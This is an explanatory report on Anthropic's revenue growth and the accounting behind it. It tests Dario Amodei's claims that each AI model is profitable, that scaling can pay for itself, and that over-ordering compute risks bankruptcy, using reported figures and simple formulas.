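# Anthropic's Revenue Growth and Dario Amodei's Argument That AI Scaling Can Pay for Itself

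## Anthropic's growth claims and what run-rate revenue measures

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks for users. Former researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a technology research firm. Dario Amodei is the chief executive. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. It held its initial public offering in November at $83 a share, a price Anthropic (2026) announced the day before trading was due to begin.

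Anthropic builds frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. Developers have spent more on each generation than on the last, and they have to pay for a new model before it earns anything. Investors have covered much of that cost so far. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Amodei argues that revenue from customers can cover the cost instead. In his account, each model earns back more than it cost, and the company loses money only because it is always paying for a much larger successor. His argument depends on very fast revenue growth, which Anthropic puts at about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025.

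Discussions of the argument often merge three separate claims: that revenue grew as fast as Anthropic says, that each model makes a profit over its life, and that revenue can pay for continued growth in computing power. Revenue can grow tenfold a year at a company that loses money on every model. A company whose models all make money can still need outside investors if the next model costs more than the earlier ones brought in.

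Growth is the easiest part to check. For a long time, the only income figures Anthropic published were run-rates, a kind of projection from recent sales, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* pointed out before the company released its accounts. Anthropic released them on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires of a company before it sells shares to the public.

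### Costs, margins and two measures of revenue

Compute is the computing capacity used to develop and run AI models, and by extension the cost of that capacity. It is Anthropic's largest expense. Based on the figures in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half of all operating expenses.

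AI developers use compute for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model, and the developer pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference is running the finished model to answer customers' requests, so its cost rises and falls with sales. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, before research and other overheads. If customers pay $100 and serving them costs $40, the gross margin is 60%. Gross margin excludes training costs, so a company can have a healthy gross margin and a large loss at the same time.

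Revenue can be stated as recognized revenue or run-rate revenue. Recognized revenue is what a company has earned in a period under accounting rules. A customer who pays $1,200 in advance for a year's service adds $100 a month to recognized revenue. Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue or ARR, takes revenue from a short recent period, usually a month, and scales it up to a year.

Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, which covers 364 days, and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Ehsan (2026) reports this formula in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, citing a November amendment to the prospectus. For example, if usage fees were $100 million over the past 28 days and customers pay $30 million a month in subscriptions, the run-rate is $1.3 billion plus $0.36 billion, or $1.66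 billion.

Because the calculation multiplies 28 days of revenue by 13, a $10 million job that a customer runs only once adds $130 million to the annualized figure. This matters more for Anthropic than for a traditional software company, whose annualized figure comes mostly from subscriptions already under contract. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments from customers, as Franzen reported. Anthropic cautions in the amendment that the figure is not a forecast, that no outside party has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. The figure can also include fees from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its usage policies. Anthropic estimates that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026, Nolan reported.

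Run-rate is still useful, because when a company is growing this fast, a recent month is a much better guide to the size of the business than last year's revenue. But run-rate measures the current pace of revenue, not the total earned over a year, and at tenfold growth the two differ by a factor of two or more.

### The run-rate series

The earliest figure in the series, about $87 million in January 2024, comes from a chart by the investment firm InterCapital, which drew on Bloomberg, CNBC and Anthropic. It is the least well supported in the series because it relies on press reporting as much as on the company. The same chart gives $1 billion for the end of 2024. That figure has better support because AllMind found that Anthropic's stated run-rates rose 47-fold over roughly sixteen months, reaching $47 billion in May 2026, which implies $1 billion around January 2025.

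When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it put its August run-rate revenue at just over $5 billion. InterCapital and Sacra both put the figure at $9 billion for the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that it reached $47 billion in May 2026, and it was $81 billion on October 31, according to the amendment that Ehsan describes.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described a "bizarre 10x per year growth in revenue". He said revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024, and from $1 billion to $9–10 billion in 2025. These figures are rounded run-rates at the turn of each year, but he did not call them that in the interview, and a listener could easily have taken them for annual sales.

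Growth in 2023 started from zero, so it cannot be called tenfold. The claim therefore rests on two years, in which revenue grew by a factor of 11.5, from $87 million to $1 billion, and then by a factor of 9, from $1 billion to $9 billion. "About tenfold" fairly describes both.

"Obviously that curve can't go on forever," Amodei told Patel, because the economy is only so large, and he guessed that it would bend somewhat during 2026. Growth instead sped up for some months, then slowed. Run-rate revenue rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May, but only 1.7-fold between May and the end of October. In its prospectus, quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), Anthropic tells investors not to expect comparable growth to continue.

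### Checking the claim against the accounts

Recognized revenue is a stricter measure than run-rate because it covers the whole year, so a company cannot pick a flattering month, and because an outside auditor has to examine the annual accounts in a US prospectus. Anthropic began selling its models in 2023 and earned $41 million that year, as Rijo and IANS both report from the filing. Its revenue was $386 million the following year and reached $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue grew 9.4 times in 2024 and 11.9 times in 2025, an average of 10.6 times a year. Reuters had reported twelvefold growth for 2025 a month before the public filing, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

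So the growth rate holds up. The revenue levels seem inconsistent at first, because Anthropic had a run-rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 but reported only half that in revenue for the year.

The answer is that the company was much smaller for most of the year, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let the run-rate be a at the start of the year and b at the end, and suppose that it grows at a constant percentage rate in between. After a fraction t of the year, the run-rate is a × (b/a)^t. Revenue accumulates at that rate from day to day, so the total for the year is the area under the curve from t = 0 to t = 1:

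revenue for the year = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result always lies between a and b, and below their midpoint, because a quantity that grows exponentially spends most of the year near the low end. With exactly tenfold growth, the year's revenue comes to 39% of the run-rate on December 31.

For 2024, a is $0.087 billion and b is $1 billion. The formula gives 0.913 / 2.44, or $0.37 billion, which is about 3% below the $0.386 billion in the accounts. That is close, given how rough the $87 million figure is. The formula can't be used for 2023 because the run rate started at zero, but linear growth from zero to $87 million would produce about $43 million in revenue over the year, compared with $41 million in the accounts.

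The formula is less accurate for 2025. With a = $1 billion and b = $9 billion, it gives 8 / 2.20, or $3.6 billion. Actual revenue was $4.585 billion, about a quarter more. Using $10 billion for b, the top of Amodei's range, raises the estimate only to $3.9 billion.

The quarterly figures show which quarters the extra revenue came from. Rijo reports revenue of $1.163 billion for the first half of 2025, including $787 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $1.382 billion. Subtracting Sacra's nine-month total of $2.545 billion from full-year revenue leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. The table compares these figures with the revenue that constant growth from $1 billion to $9 billion would have produced.

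| 2025 | Revenue at constant growth | Actual revenue | Actual growth on previous quarter | Run-rate implied at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $0.33 billion | $0.38 billion | – | $2.2 billion |
| Second quarter | $0.58 billion | $0.79 billion | 2.1 times | $4.4 billion |
| Third quarter | $1.00 billion | $1.38 billion | 1.8 times | $6.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter | $1.73 billion | $2.04 billion | 1.5 times | $9.7 billion |
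| Full year | $3.64 billion | $4.59 billion | | |

Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and quarterly growth then slowed to 1.5 times by the end of the year. At a constant rate, each quarter's revenue would have been 1.7 times that of the quarter before. Because growth came early, Anthropic reached a high run-rate sooner than it would have at a constant rate, and collected revenue at that level for more months. This explains why recognized revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 (11.9 times against 9.4) while run-rate grew more slowly (9 times against 11.5).

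The last column uses the formula in reverse. Starting from a run-rate of $1 billion on January 1, it calculates the run-rate at the end of each quarter that would yield the revenue in the accounts. The method is rough, because it assumes smooth growth within each quarter and treats the rounded $1 billion as exact. Even so, it puts the run-rate between $5.1 billion and $5.9 billion during August, when Anthropic had said just over $5 billion, and at about $9.7 billion at the end of December, for which Amodei said $9–10 billion. The figures Anthropic and Amodei gave in 2025 and early 2026 thus agree with accounts that nobody outside the company could see at the time. If Anthropic had inflated its run-rates much, for instance by picking unusually good months, the implied figures would have been well below the published ones.

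### Sales through cloud marketplaces

A separate dispute is over what counts as revenue. Many customers buy Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where they already rent computing, and the platform keeps a cut. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes this way, Nolan reported, citing the prospectus.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider and the provider keeps $20. Under gross reporting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue and no expense, so the profit is the same.

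Anthropic reports gross revenue. OpenAI reports net revenue on certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, recording only its own share, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), which drew partly on reporting by The Information. Under US accounting rules, the principal in a sale reports the full price, while an agent, who only arranges the sale, reports a commission. The principal is roughly the party that controls the service before the customer gets it and is responsible for delivering it. Anthropic regards itself as the principal in each transaction, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate.

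Both companies may be following the rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.

Before the prospectus was released, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explained that Anthropic lists the cloud providers' share under sales and marketing. The corresponding line in the prospectus, "sales, marketing and partnerships", was $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, or 19% of revenue, as Franzen reported. If the providers' share is all in that line, it must be less than 19% of revenue, because the line also covers advertising and other selling costs. A person familiar with the company's finances told Axios that net reporting would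 lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%. If about half of sales go through the marketplaces, the providers would keep roughly 12% to 20% of what those customers pay. These figures are plausible together, but the 6–10% estimate comes from a single anonymous source.

A difference of this size matters when people compare the two companies' revenue, as Amodei has done. He told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn in late 2025 that Anthropic's revenue would quite likely pass OpenAI's within a year. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was on track to exceed $40 billion. Axios estimates that putting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis would shrink the $25 billion gap to between $19 billion and $21 billion, so accounting explains some of Anthropic's lead but not most of it.

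Gross margin is more sensitive than revenue to the choice between gross and net reporting, at least if the providers' cut is counted as a sales and marketing expense. Suppose serving the customer costs $40 on the same $100 sale. On a gross basis the margin is 60%, because the provider's $20 is deducted after gross profit is calculated. On a net basis Anthropic keeps $40 of $80 in revenue, a margin of 50%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's margins are therefore comparable only when both are calculated on the same basis.

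If Anthropic reports gross revenue every year, the cloud providers' cut distorts its growth rate only to the extent that the cut changes as a fraction of revenue. In an extreme case, if the providers had taken nothing in 2024 and 10% of Anthropic's total revenue in 2025, net revenue would have grown 10.7-fold in 2025, compared with 11.9-fold for gross revenue. Even if they had taken nothing in 2024 and the full 19% ceiling from 2026 had applied in 2025, net revenue would have grown 9.6-fold.

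## The claim that each model is profitable while the company loses money

Anthropic's revenue grew about as fast as Amodei said. He also claims that each model makes a profit, even in years when the company loses money. That claim depends on treating each model as if it were a separate company.

Amodei explained the argument in August 2025 to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*. He repeated it with different numbers in the February 2026 interview with Patel. Both times he invented the numbers to make the logic clear and did not present them as Anthropic's accounts. He called the first example a "cartoonish cartoon example" and the second "stylized".

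### Two worked examples

In the version Amodei gave Collison, a developer spends $100 million to train a model in 2023. The model brings in $200 million in 2024, while the developer spends $1 billion on the next one. That model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the developer spends $10 billion on a third. To keep the example simple, Amodei left out the cost of serving customers.

| Year | Revenue from the current model | Training cost of the next model | Company's result | Lifetime profit of the current model |
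|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | –$0.1 billion | – |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | –$0.8 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion | $1 billion |

The company loses $8.9 billion over the three years, even though its first two models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion. The difference is the $10 billion it has spent on the third model, which hasn't brought in any revenue yet. The company ends up $11.1 billion ahead if that model also earns twice its cost and the company then stops training, but its loss remains $8.9 billion if the model earns nothing.

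Amodei compared this to founding a second, far more expensive company while the first is still paying off. He also compared it to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if the first succeeds, then a hundred.

The example works only if a model that costs ten times as much also earns about ten times as much. Amodei told Collison that spending ten times more might raise a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, and that a pharmaceutical company would often value the better model at about ten times as much. This was his impression from talking to customers, and he gave no data.

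Amodei has said that "each model makes money, but the company loses money." The example he gave Patel includes the cost of serving customers. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, which leaves a gross profit of $3 billion, or a gross margin of 75%. Subtracting the training cost leaves a lifetime profit of $2 billion. In the same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

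### When one model can pay for the next

Both examples follow the same pattern. Let C be the cost of training a model, k the gross profit it earns per dollar of training, and g the factor by which training cost grows from one model to the next. Then:

lifetime profit of the model = kC − C = (k − 1)C

company's result while it sells that model and trains the next = kC − gC = (k − g)C

A model is profitable if k is above 1, but scaling pays for itself only if k is at least g. When k is between 1 and g, every model makes money but the company loses money every year, and the loss grows by a factor of g with each generation. Salaries and other overheads are additional costs, unless C already includes them.

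In the first example, k is 2 and g is 10, so each model pays for a fifth of its successor. In the second, k is 3 and g is 10, so each model pays for three-tenths. Investors or lenders have to supply the rest. The examples show how a company with good products can report enormous losses, but on these numbers scaling can't pay for itself. Amodei doesn't say it can at this stage. He told Patel that the losses come from an "exponential scale-up phase", and he expects them to end when that phase does.

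Tenfold growth may also be too high an assumption. Amodei told Patel that compute was growing about threefold a year, and with g at 3, the model in his second example would earn just enough to pay for its successor. Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster than that. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that it rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to training costs. If training costs grew fourfold, a model with a k of 3 would cover three-quarters of the cost of the next one.

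How quickly the money comes back also matters, because g measures how much costs rise between paying for a model and collecting its profits. Suppose training costs grow fourfold a year. If the gross profit arrives after six months on average, costs have only doubled, and a k of 2 is enough. If it arrives after eighteen months, costs have risen eightfold.

Collison asked whether models pay back their cost in nine or twelve months, an investment he would consider easy to justify. Amodei declined to make "any specific claims" and said only that the business "looks very viable" when viewed model by model. He gave no actual value for k in either interview.

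### Which costs belong to a model

The examples treat training as one cost that belongs to one model. In practice, a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, data and researchers' salaries, and much of that work contributes to several models. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that software progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Developers use research compute to run these tests, and if an experiment improves five later models, its cost doesn't belong to any one of them.

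The final training run may be a small part of the total. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). That count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, according to a clarification cited in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

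A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million to $210 million. This assumes the run uses Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and that each chip runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 to $3 an hour. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on training at $4.1 billion in 2025, enough for 20 to 30 such runs. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply to backslashN that "most" allows for some much larger models. Even so, a large part of the money probably went on work other than the final runs of released models.

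Whether a model is profitable can depend on which costs are counted. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research and training, including $200 million on the final run, and the model earns a gross profit of $600 million. Counting only the final run, k is 3 and the model is very profitable. Counting everything, k is 0.6 and the model loses $400 million. Amodei didn't say which costs he had in mind. His figures of $1 billion and $10 billion per model look more like research budgets than the price of a run under 10^26 operations, but he made them up, so they don't establish which costs he meant.

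Even the cost of a training run can be hard to assign to a single model. Kaplan published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss, although their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. One would expect this if the three shared most of their pretraining and Anthropic improved them afterwards. In that case, an accountant could charge the whole shared cost to the first model, which would make the other two look almost free, or divide it among all three.

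A defender of Amodei's argument can reply that charging all research to the current model is also unfair, since later models also use the results. Comparing all research spending in one period with all gross profit in the next avoids dividing up shared costs, but it tests whether a round of research spending pays off, not whether each model does.

### How long a model earns money

Patel raised a more basic objection, that a developer has to keep training new models to stay at the frontier. If it stopped, he said, it would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins to a rival with a better model. On this view, training the next model is a running cost of the business, and the company can never keep the lifetime profit of (k − 1)C because it has to spend gC to hold on to its customers.

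Patel's two months were an illustration, not an estimate, but a model's profitability does depend heavily on its lifespan. If the model in Amodei's second example earns its $3 billion evenly over a year, it recovers half its training cost after two months and all of it after four.

Amodei agreed that training the next model is a big part of running a frontier developer, and he said elsewhere in the interview that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose demand. But he argued that the cost of the next model will eventually stop rising. If g falls to 1, the company's annual result becomes (k − 1)C, the same as the model's lifetime profit, and Patel's distinction no longer matters.

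The claim also has a partial defense that doesn't depend on the future. Some of the money spent on a successor model keeps existing customers and some attracts new ones, and only the first part is a running cost. A company whose revenue grows tenfold in a year is clearly getting more from its new models than the business it already had. But how much it must spend to keep that business depends on its rivals' spending, which it doesn't control.

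The best outside test concerns OpenAI. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated whether GPT-5 earned back its cost while it was OpenAI's leading model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They worked mainly from press reports and OpenAI's public statements. Because OpenAI's finances are not available for individual models, they counted all its revenue in that period, including sales of older models.

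They put revenue at $6 billion and the cost of inference at about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, a margin of around 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up that profit, even before research. They estimated the cost of developing GPT-5 as all of OpenAI's research and development spending between the release of o3, an earlier model, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August. That came to about $5 billion, including salaries and data. Dividing the gross profit by this cost gives a k of 0.4, so GPT-5 fell well short of paying for itself.

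The $5 billion figure could be too high or too low, because OpenAI had worked on GPT-5 before April and some of what it spent after April helped later models. Sevilla and colleagues say there is no clear way to assign research to one model, and they call their calculation illustrative. But the shortfall remains under fairly generous assumptions. At a gross margin of 45%, the top of their range, gross profit would be $2.7 billion. They also estimate that OpenAI used 40% to 50% of its inference compute to serve people who pay nothing. Treating that compute as a marketing expense would raise gross profit to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still less than $5 billion.

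Models recover more of their development costs when they are sold for longer. When the analysts extended the period to February 2026 and included a successor, GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to around $4 billion and development costs to more than $7 billion, a ratio (k) of a little under 0.6. They thought another three months might bring the whole group of models to break-even.

This is evidence against the claim that frontier models in general pay for themselves, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic. Sevilla and colleagues chose OpenAI because more of its figures were public. They report that Anthropic was projecting a gross margin of around 40% in December 2025, not far above OpenAI's and well below the 75% in Amodei's second example. At a 40% margin, the $4 billion of revenue in that example would yield $1.6 billion of gross profit. The model would still be profitable, with a k of 1.6,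 but its gross profit would cover only 16% of the cost of its $10 billion successor.

A loss on one model also doesn't prove that training it was a mistake. A model can attract customers and investors, and the research behind it can improve the next one. Sevilla and colleagues therefore consider it very possible that AI companies will become profitable. But an investor who accepts this reasoning is betting on future models rather than relying on the claim that each existing one has already paid off.

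### Whether training costs level off

Amodei's argument that the losses will end depends on g falling. He told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, but that compute is growing much faster, so the size of the economy must eventually limit spending on it. After that, he expects developers to keep improving their algorithms while spending roughly the same amount on each new model. Patel objected that the economy would grow too, but Amodei's argument is stronger, because a cost that triples every year soon overtakes an economy that grows by 20%.

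"Soon" could still mean years of losses. By Amodei's rough figures, the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. If spending started at $150 billion a year and tripled annually, it would match a world economy of around $120 trillion in about six years. Investors would presumably refuse to cover the losses long before then.

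Chip supply may limit growth sooner. When Epoch AI examined the question in May 2026, the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so they had been able to expand their compute faster than the world total. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how fast the industry can add capacity. Epoch AI adds that this constraint could also slow revenue growth, so k might fall along with g.

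It also matters why spending levels off. Amodei described two possibilities to Collison. Training costs could rise until models can't get any larger, leaving the developer with a big and very profitable business. Or models could stop improving, and the developer would have paid for a final round of training that brings little benefit. Amodei thought this would be a one-time loss, but it could be a large one. If the $10 billion model in his first example did no better than its predecessor and earned $2 billion a year, it would take five years to recover its cost. It might keep earning that long, since nothing better would replace it, but rivals would also have time to catch up and cut their prices.

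### Whether margins survive competition

If rivals can offer models that are just as good, customers will buy the cheapest, and a developer may not recover its training costs even after those costs stop growing. Amodei answered Patel that the industry will have only a few firms, and that they won't compete their margins down to zero. He cited the economic concept of Cournot equilibrium.

In Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to produce, given what the others produce, and the total determines the price. A firm that produces more sells more but lowers the price of everything it sells, so it holds back before the price reaches its costs. In the simplest version, the firms are identical, each unit costs c to produce, and the price falls in a straight line from a as total output rises. With N firms, the price settles at:

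price = (a + N × c) / (N + 1)

If a is $100 and c is $20, a monopolist charges $60, three firms charge $40, and ten firms charge about $27. With three firms the gross margin is 50%, and it approaches zero only as the number of firms becomes very large.

The result depends on how firms compete. In Bertrand competition, firms sell identical products, compete by setting prices, and have enough capacity to serve everyone. Two firms are then enough to push the price down to cost, because each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Cournot's model fits better when firms must choose their capacity in advance, as AI developers do when they order data centers.

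Amodei gave Patel two reasons to expect lasting margins. First, a newcomer might have to invest $100 billion and match the incumbents' expertise, and its entry would then lower everyone's profits. He compared AI to cloud computing, which has three or perhaps four big providers. Second, models differ more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, he said, even different types of coding, so customers can't simply switch to the cheapest.

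Cournot's model explains why k can stay above zero, but Amodei's argument needs more than that. For an AI model to be profitable, k must be above 1, which means that gross profit also has to cover training. Amodei expects companies to compete by raising their research budgets, which could use up the gross profit they keep by having few competitors. Patel pointed out that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei attributed this to the scale-up in compute, which brings the argument back to g.

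Patel also doubted that a leading developer could keep its advantage. He said that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms, and that AI research depends heavily on intellectual ability, which advanced AI would make abundant. Amodei conceded that if AI models could build other AI models, that ability might spread throughout the economy. But he thought this would erode the advantages of every kind of company, not just AI developers. He added that parts of AI research are moving more slowly than coding. Even if other industries suffered too, investors who had paid for several generations of training would still lose money.

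Kaplan's disclosure strengthens Patel's objection. If most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, a rival that learned Anthropic's methods could train a similar model for perhaps $200 million in compute, a tiny fraction of the $100 billion that Amodei imagined a newcomer spending. The rival would still need data centers to serve customers at scale. The research behind Anthropic's models would protect its margins only until others learned or rediscovered the results.

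## Forecasting demand and buying compute in advance

Amodei's second explanation to Patel was that AI companies lose money when they overestimate demand. Developers have to order compute a year or two before they can use it, because data centers take that long to build or reserve. They order as much as they expect to need, and customers then decide how much of it they will pay for. If demand is higher than a company expected, Amodei said, it makes a profit. This explanation doesn't require treating each model as a separate company.

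### Splitting compute between customers and research

In Amodei's example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half goes to training. The example leaves out salaries and other overheads, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. Amodei called this a "toy model" and said it described where he expected the industry to be in a year or two.

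The company fixes the $100 billion compute budget in advance, but demand determines how much of it serves customers and how much goes to research. Suppose customers want only $25 billion worth of compute. The remaining $75 billion worth goes to research, which lets the company train stronger models than it had planned, but revenue is only $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion. If customers want $70 billion worth, revenue is $210 billion and profit is $110 billion, but research gets only $30 billion worth of compute.

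A general rule follows. Let K be the compute bill, r the share of it that goes to research, and m the gross margin. Serving customers costs (1 − r)K, and that cost is a fraction 1 − m of revenue, so:

profit = (1 − r)K / (1 − m) − K = K(m − r) / (1 − m)

The company makes a profit if research's share of compute, r, is below the gross margin, m. In Amodei's example the margin is two thirds, so spending on compute to serve customers can fall a third below the forecast, from $50 billion to about $33 billion, before the profit disappears. However, he told Patel that the company stops being profitable if demand falls short of $50 billion.

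That allowance depends on a high margin. *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (Deep News, 2026), which relays reporting by the technology news site The Information, estimates Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion. At the 40% margin Anthropic expected for that year, serving customers took about $2.7 billion of this. Training cost another $4.1 billion, so research took 60% of compute, far above the 40% margin. Compute therefore cost $2.3 billion more than revenue, even though revenue was well above what Anthropic had forecast at the start of the year. Underestimating demand reduces a loss, but it produces a profit only if the margin is high enough.

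By the first half of 2026, revenue more than covered compute, because research's share of compute was smaller than the gross margin. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in that period, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That was 15% of revenue, which left a gross margin of 85%, and about 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill, which left at most 73% for research. Kahn also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but this exceeds the entire compute bill and probably includes salaries.

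Amodei's model also assumes that a company short of compute cuts back on research. The company can instead buy more compute at short notice, usually at a high price. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss.

### The bankruptcy example

Amodei used a larger example to explain why Anthropic doesn't order compute for the growth it hopes to see. Its run-rate revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that grew tenfold a year for two more years, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then. Contracts last for years, so he put the full obligation at $5 trillion over five years. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. He said fivefold annual growth or a one-year delay would also be ruinous.

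| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Run-rate at the end of 2027 | Annual shortfall at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | None |
| About ninefold a year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The $800 billion case is less alarming than Amodei made it sound. A company that had just grown ninefold two years in a row would probably keep growing, and its revenue would have to rise only about 54% over the next twelve months for the year's total to reach $1 trillion. The company in his example also spends all its expected revenue on compute, which leaves no room for a shortfall. If it instead spent two thirds, as in the half-and-half model, it would order $667 billion of compute and have $133 billion left from $800 billion of revenue.

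A delay does much more damage. If revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028, it totals about $391 billion for the year, leaving the company $609 billion short in the first year of its contracts. Even the smaller order of $667 billion would leave a gap of $276 billion.

Run-rate revenue reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, so tenfold growth was nearly right for the first of the two years. But Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, projected revenue of $136 billion for 2027, according to a social media post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026). If that projection is even roughly correct, an order for $1 trillion a year would have bankrupted the company.

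### Fixed payments, resale and rescue

The example assumes the company must pay for everything it ordered, can't resell what it doesn't need, and can't raise more money. Anthropic's actual position is somewhat more flexible.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the prospectus that about 70% of Anthropic's compute contracts by value cannot be cancelled. Some of the rest can be ended at short notice. InterCapital notes that either side can withdraw from the $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX, which runs through May 2029, with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can also take the capacity away. A company that could cancel 30% of a $1 trillion order would still owe $700 billion, which it could cover with revenue of $800 billion but not with $250 billion. Staggered contracts also help, because a company can order less for later years once it sees demand weakening. Anthropic's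 contracts start at various dates between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Resale would work best if only one developer had misjudged demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic but also need compute for their own AI products, so they might take capacity back. In the fivefold case, a company with a gross margin of two thirds would need only $83 billion of compute for its customers. To close the gap, it would have to sell the remaining $917 billion at 82 cents on the dollar and give up all research. It couldn't get that price if every developer had overestimated demand and was selling at once.

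Anthropic also has much more money than it did when Amodei gave the interview. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, Tully reported, and the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total, about $203 billion, would cover a year's shortfall in the $800 billion case but only a third of the shortfall from a year's delay. New investors would be hard to find after a shortfall that large. Suppliers might be more patient, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and would lose both a customer and their investment if it failed.

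But customers can leave, often with little or no notice. Amodei argued that Anthropic could rely on its revenue because businesses are less fickle than consumers, but Kahn reported that the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. These commitments are the kind of hedge Amodei said didn't exist, but they are tiny compared with the sums in his example.

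With all these protections, a developer could survive a forecast that was 20% too high, but probably not ordering compute for tenfold growth a year too early, the error Amodei worried about most.

### Whether a company that expects powerful AI should buy more

Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's other views. Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large number of AI systems that each match a Nobel Prize winner, and his hunch was that it would arrive within one or two years. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If banks and drug companies were slow to become customers, he said, the AI systems could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

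Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in revenue. Companies have to approve new software, train staff and change how they work, and a new drug has to go through trials and manufacturing. He thought revenue in the trillions might follow the technology by one or two years, or conceivably five. A company that had ordered compute for mid-2027 could go bankrupt if the technology arrived in mid-2028.

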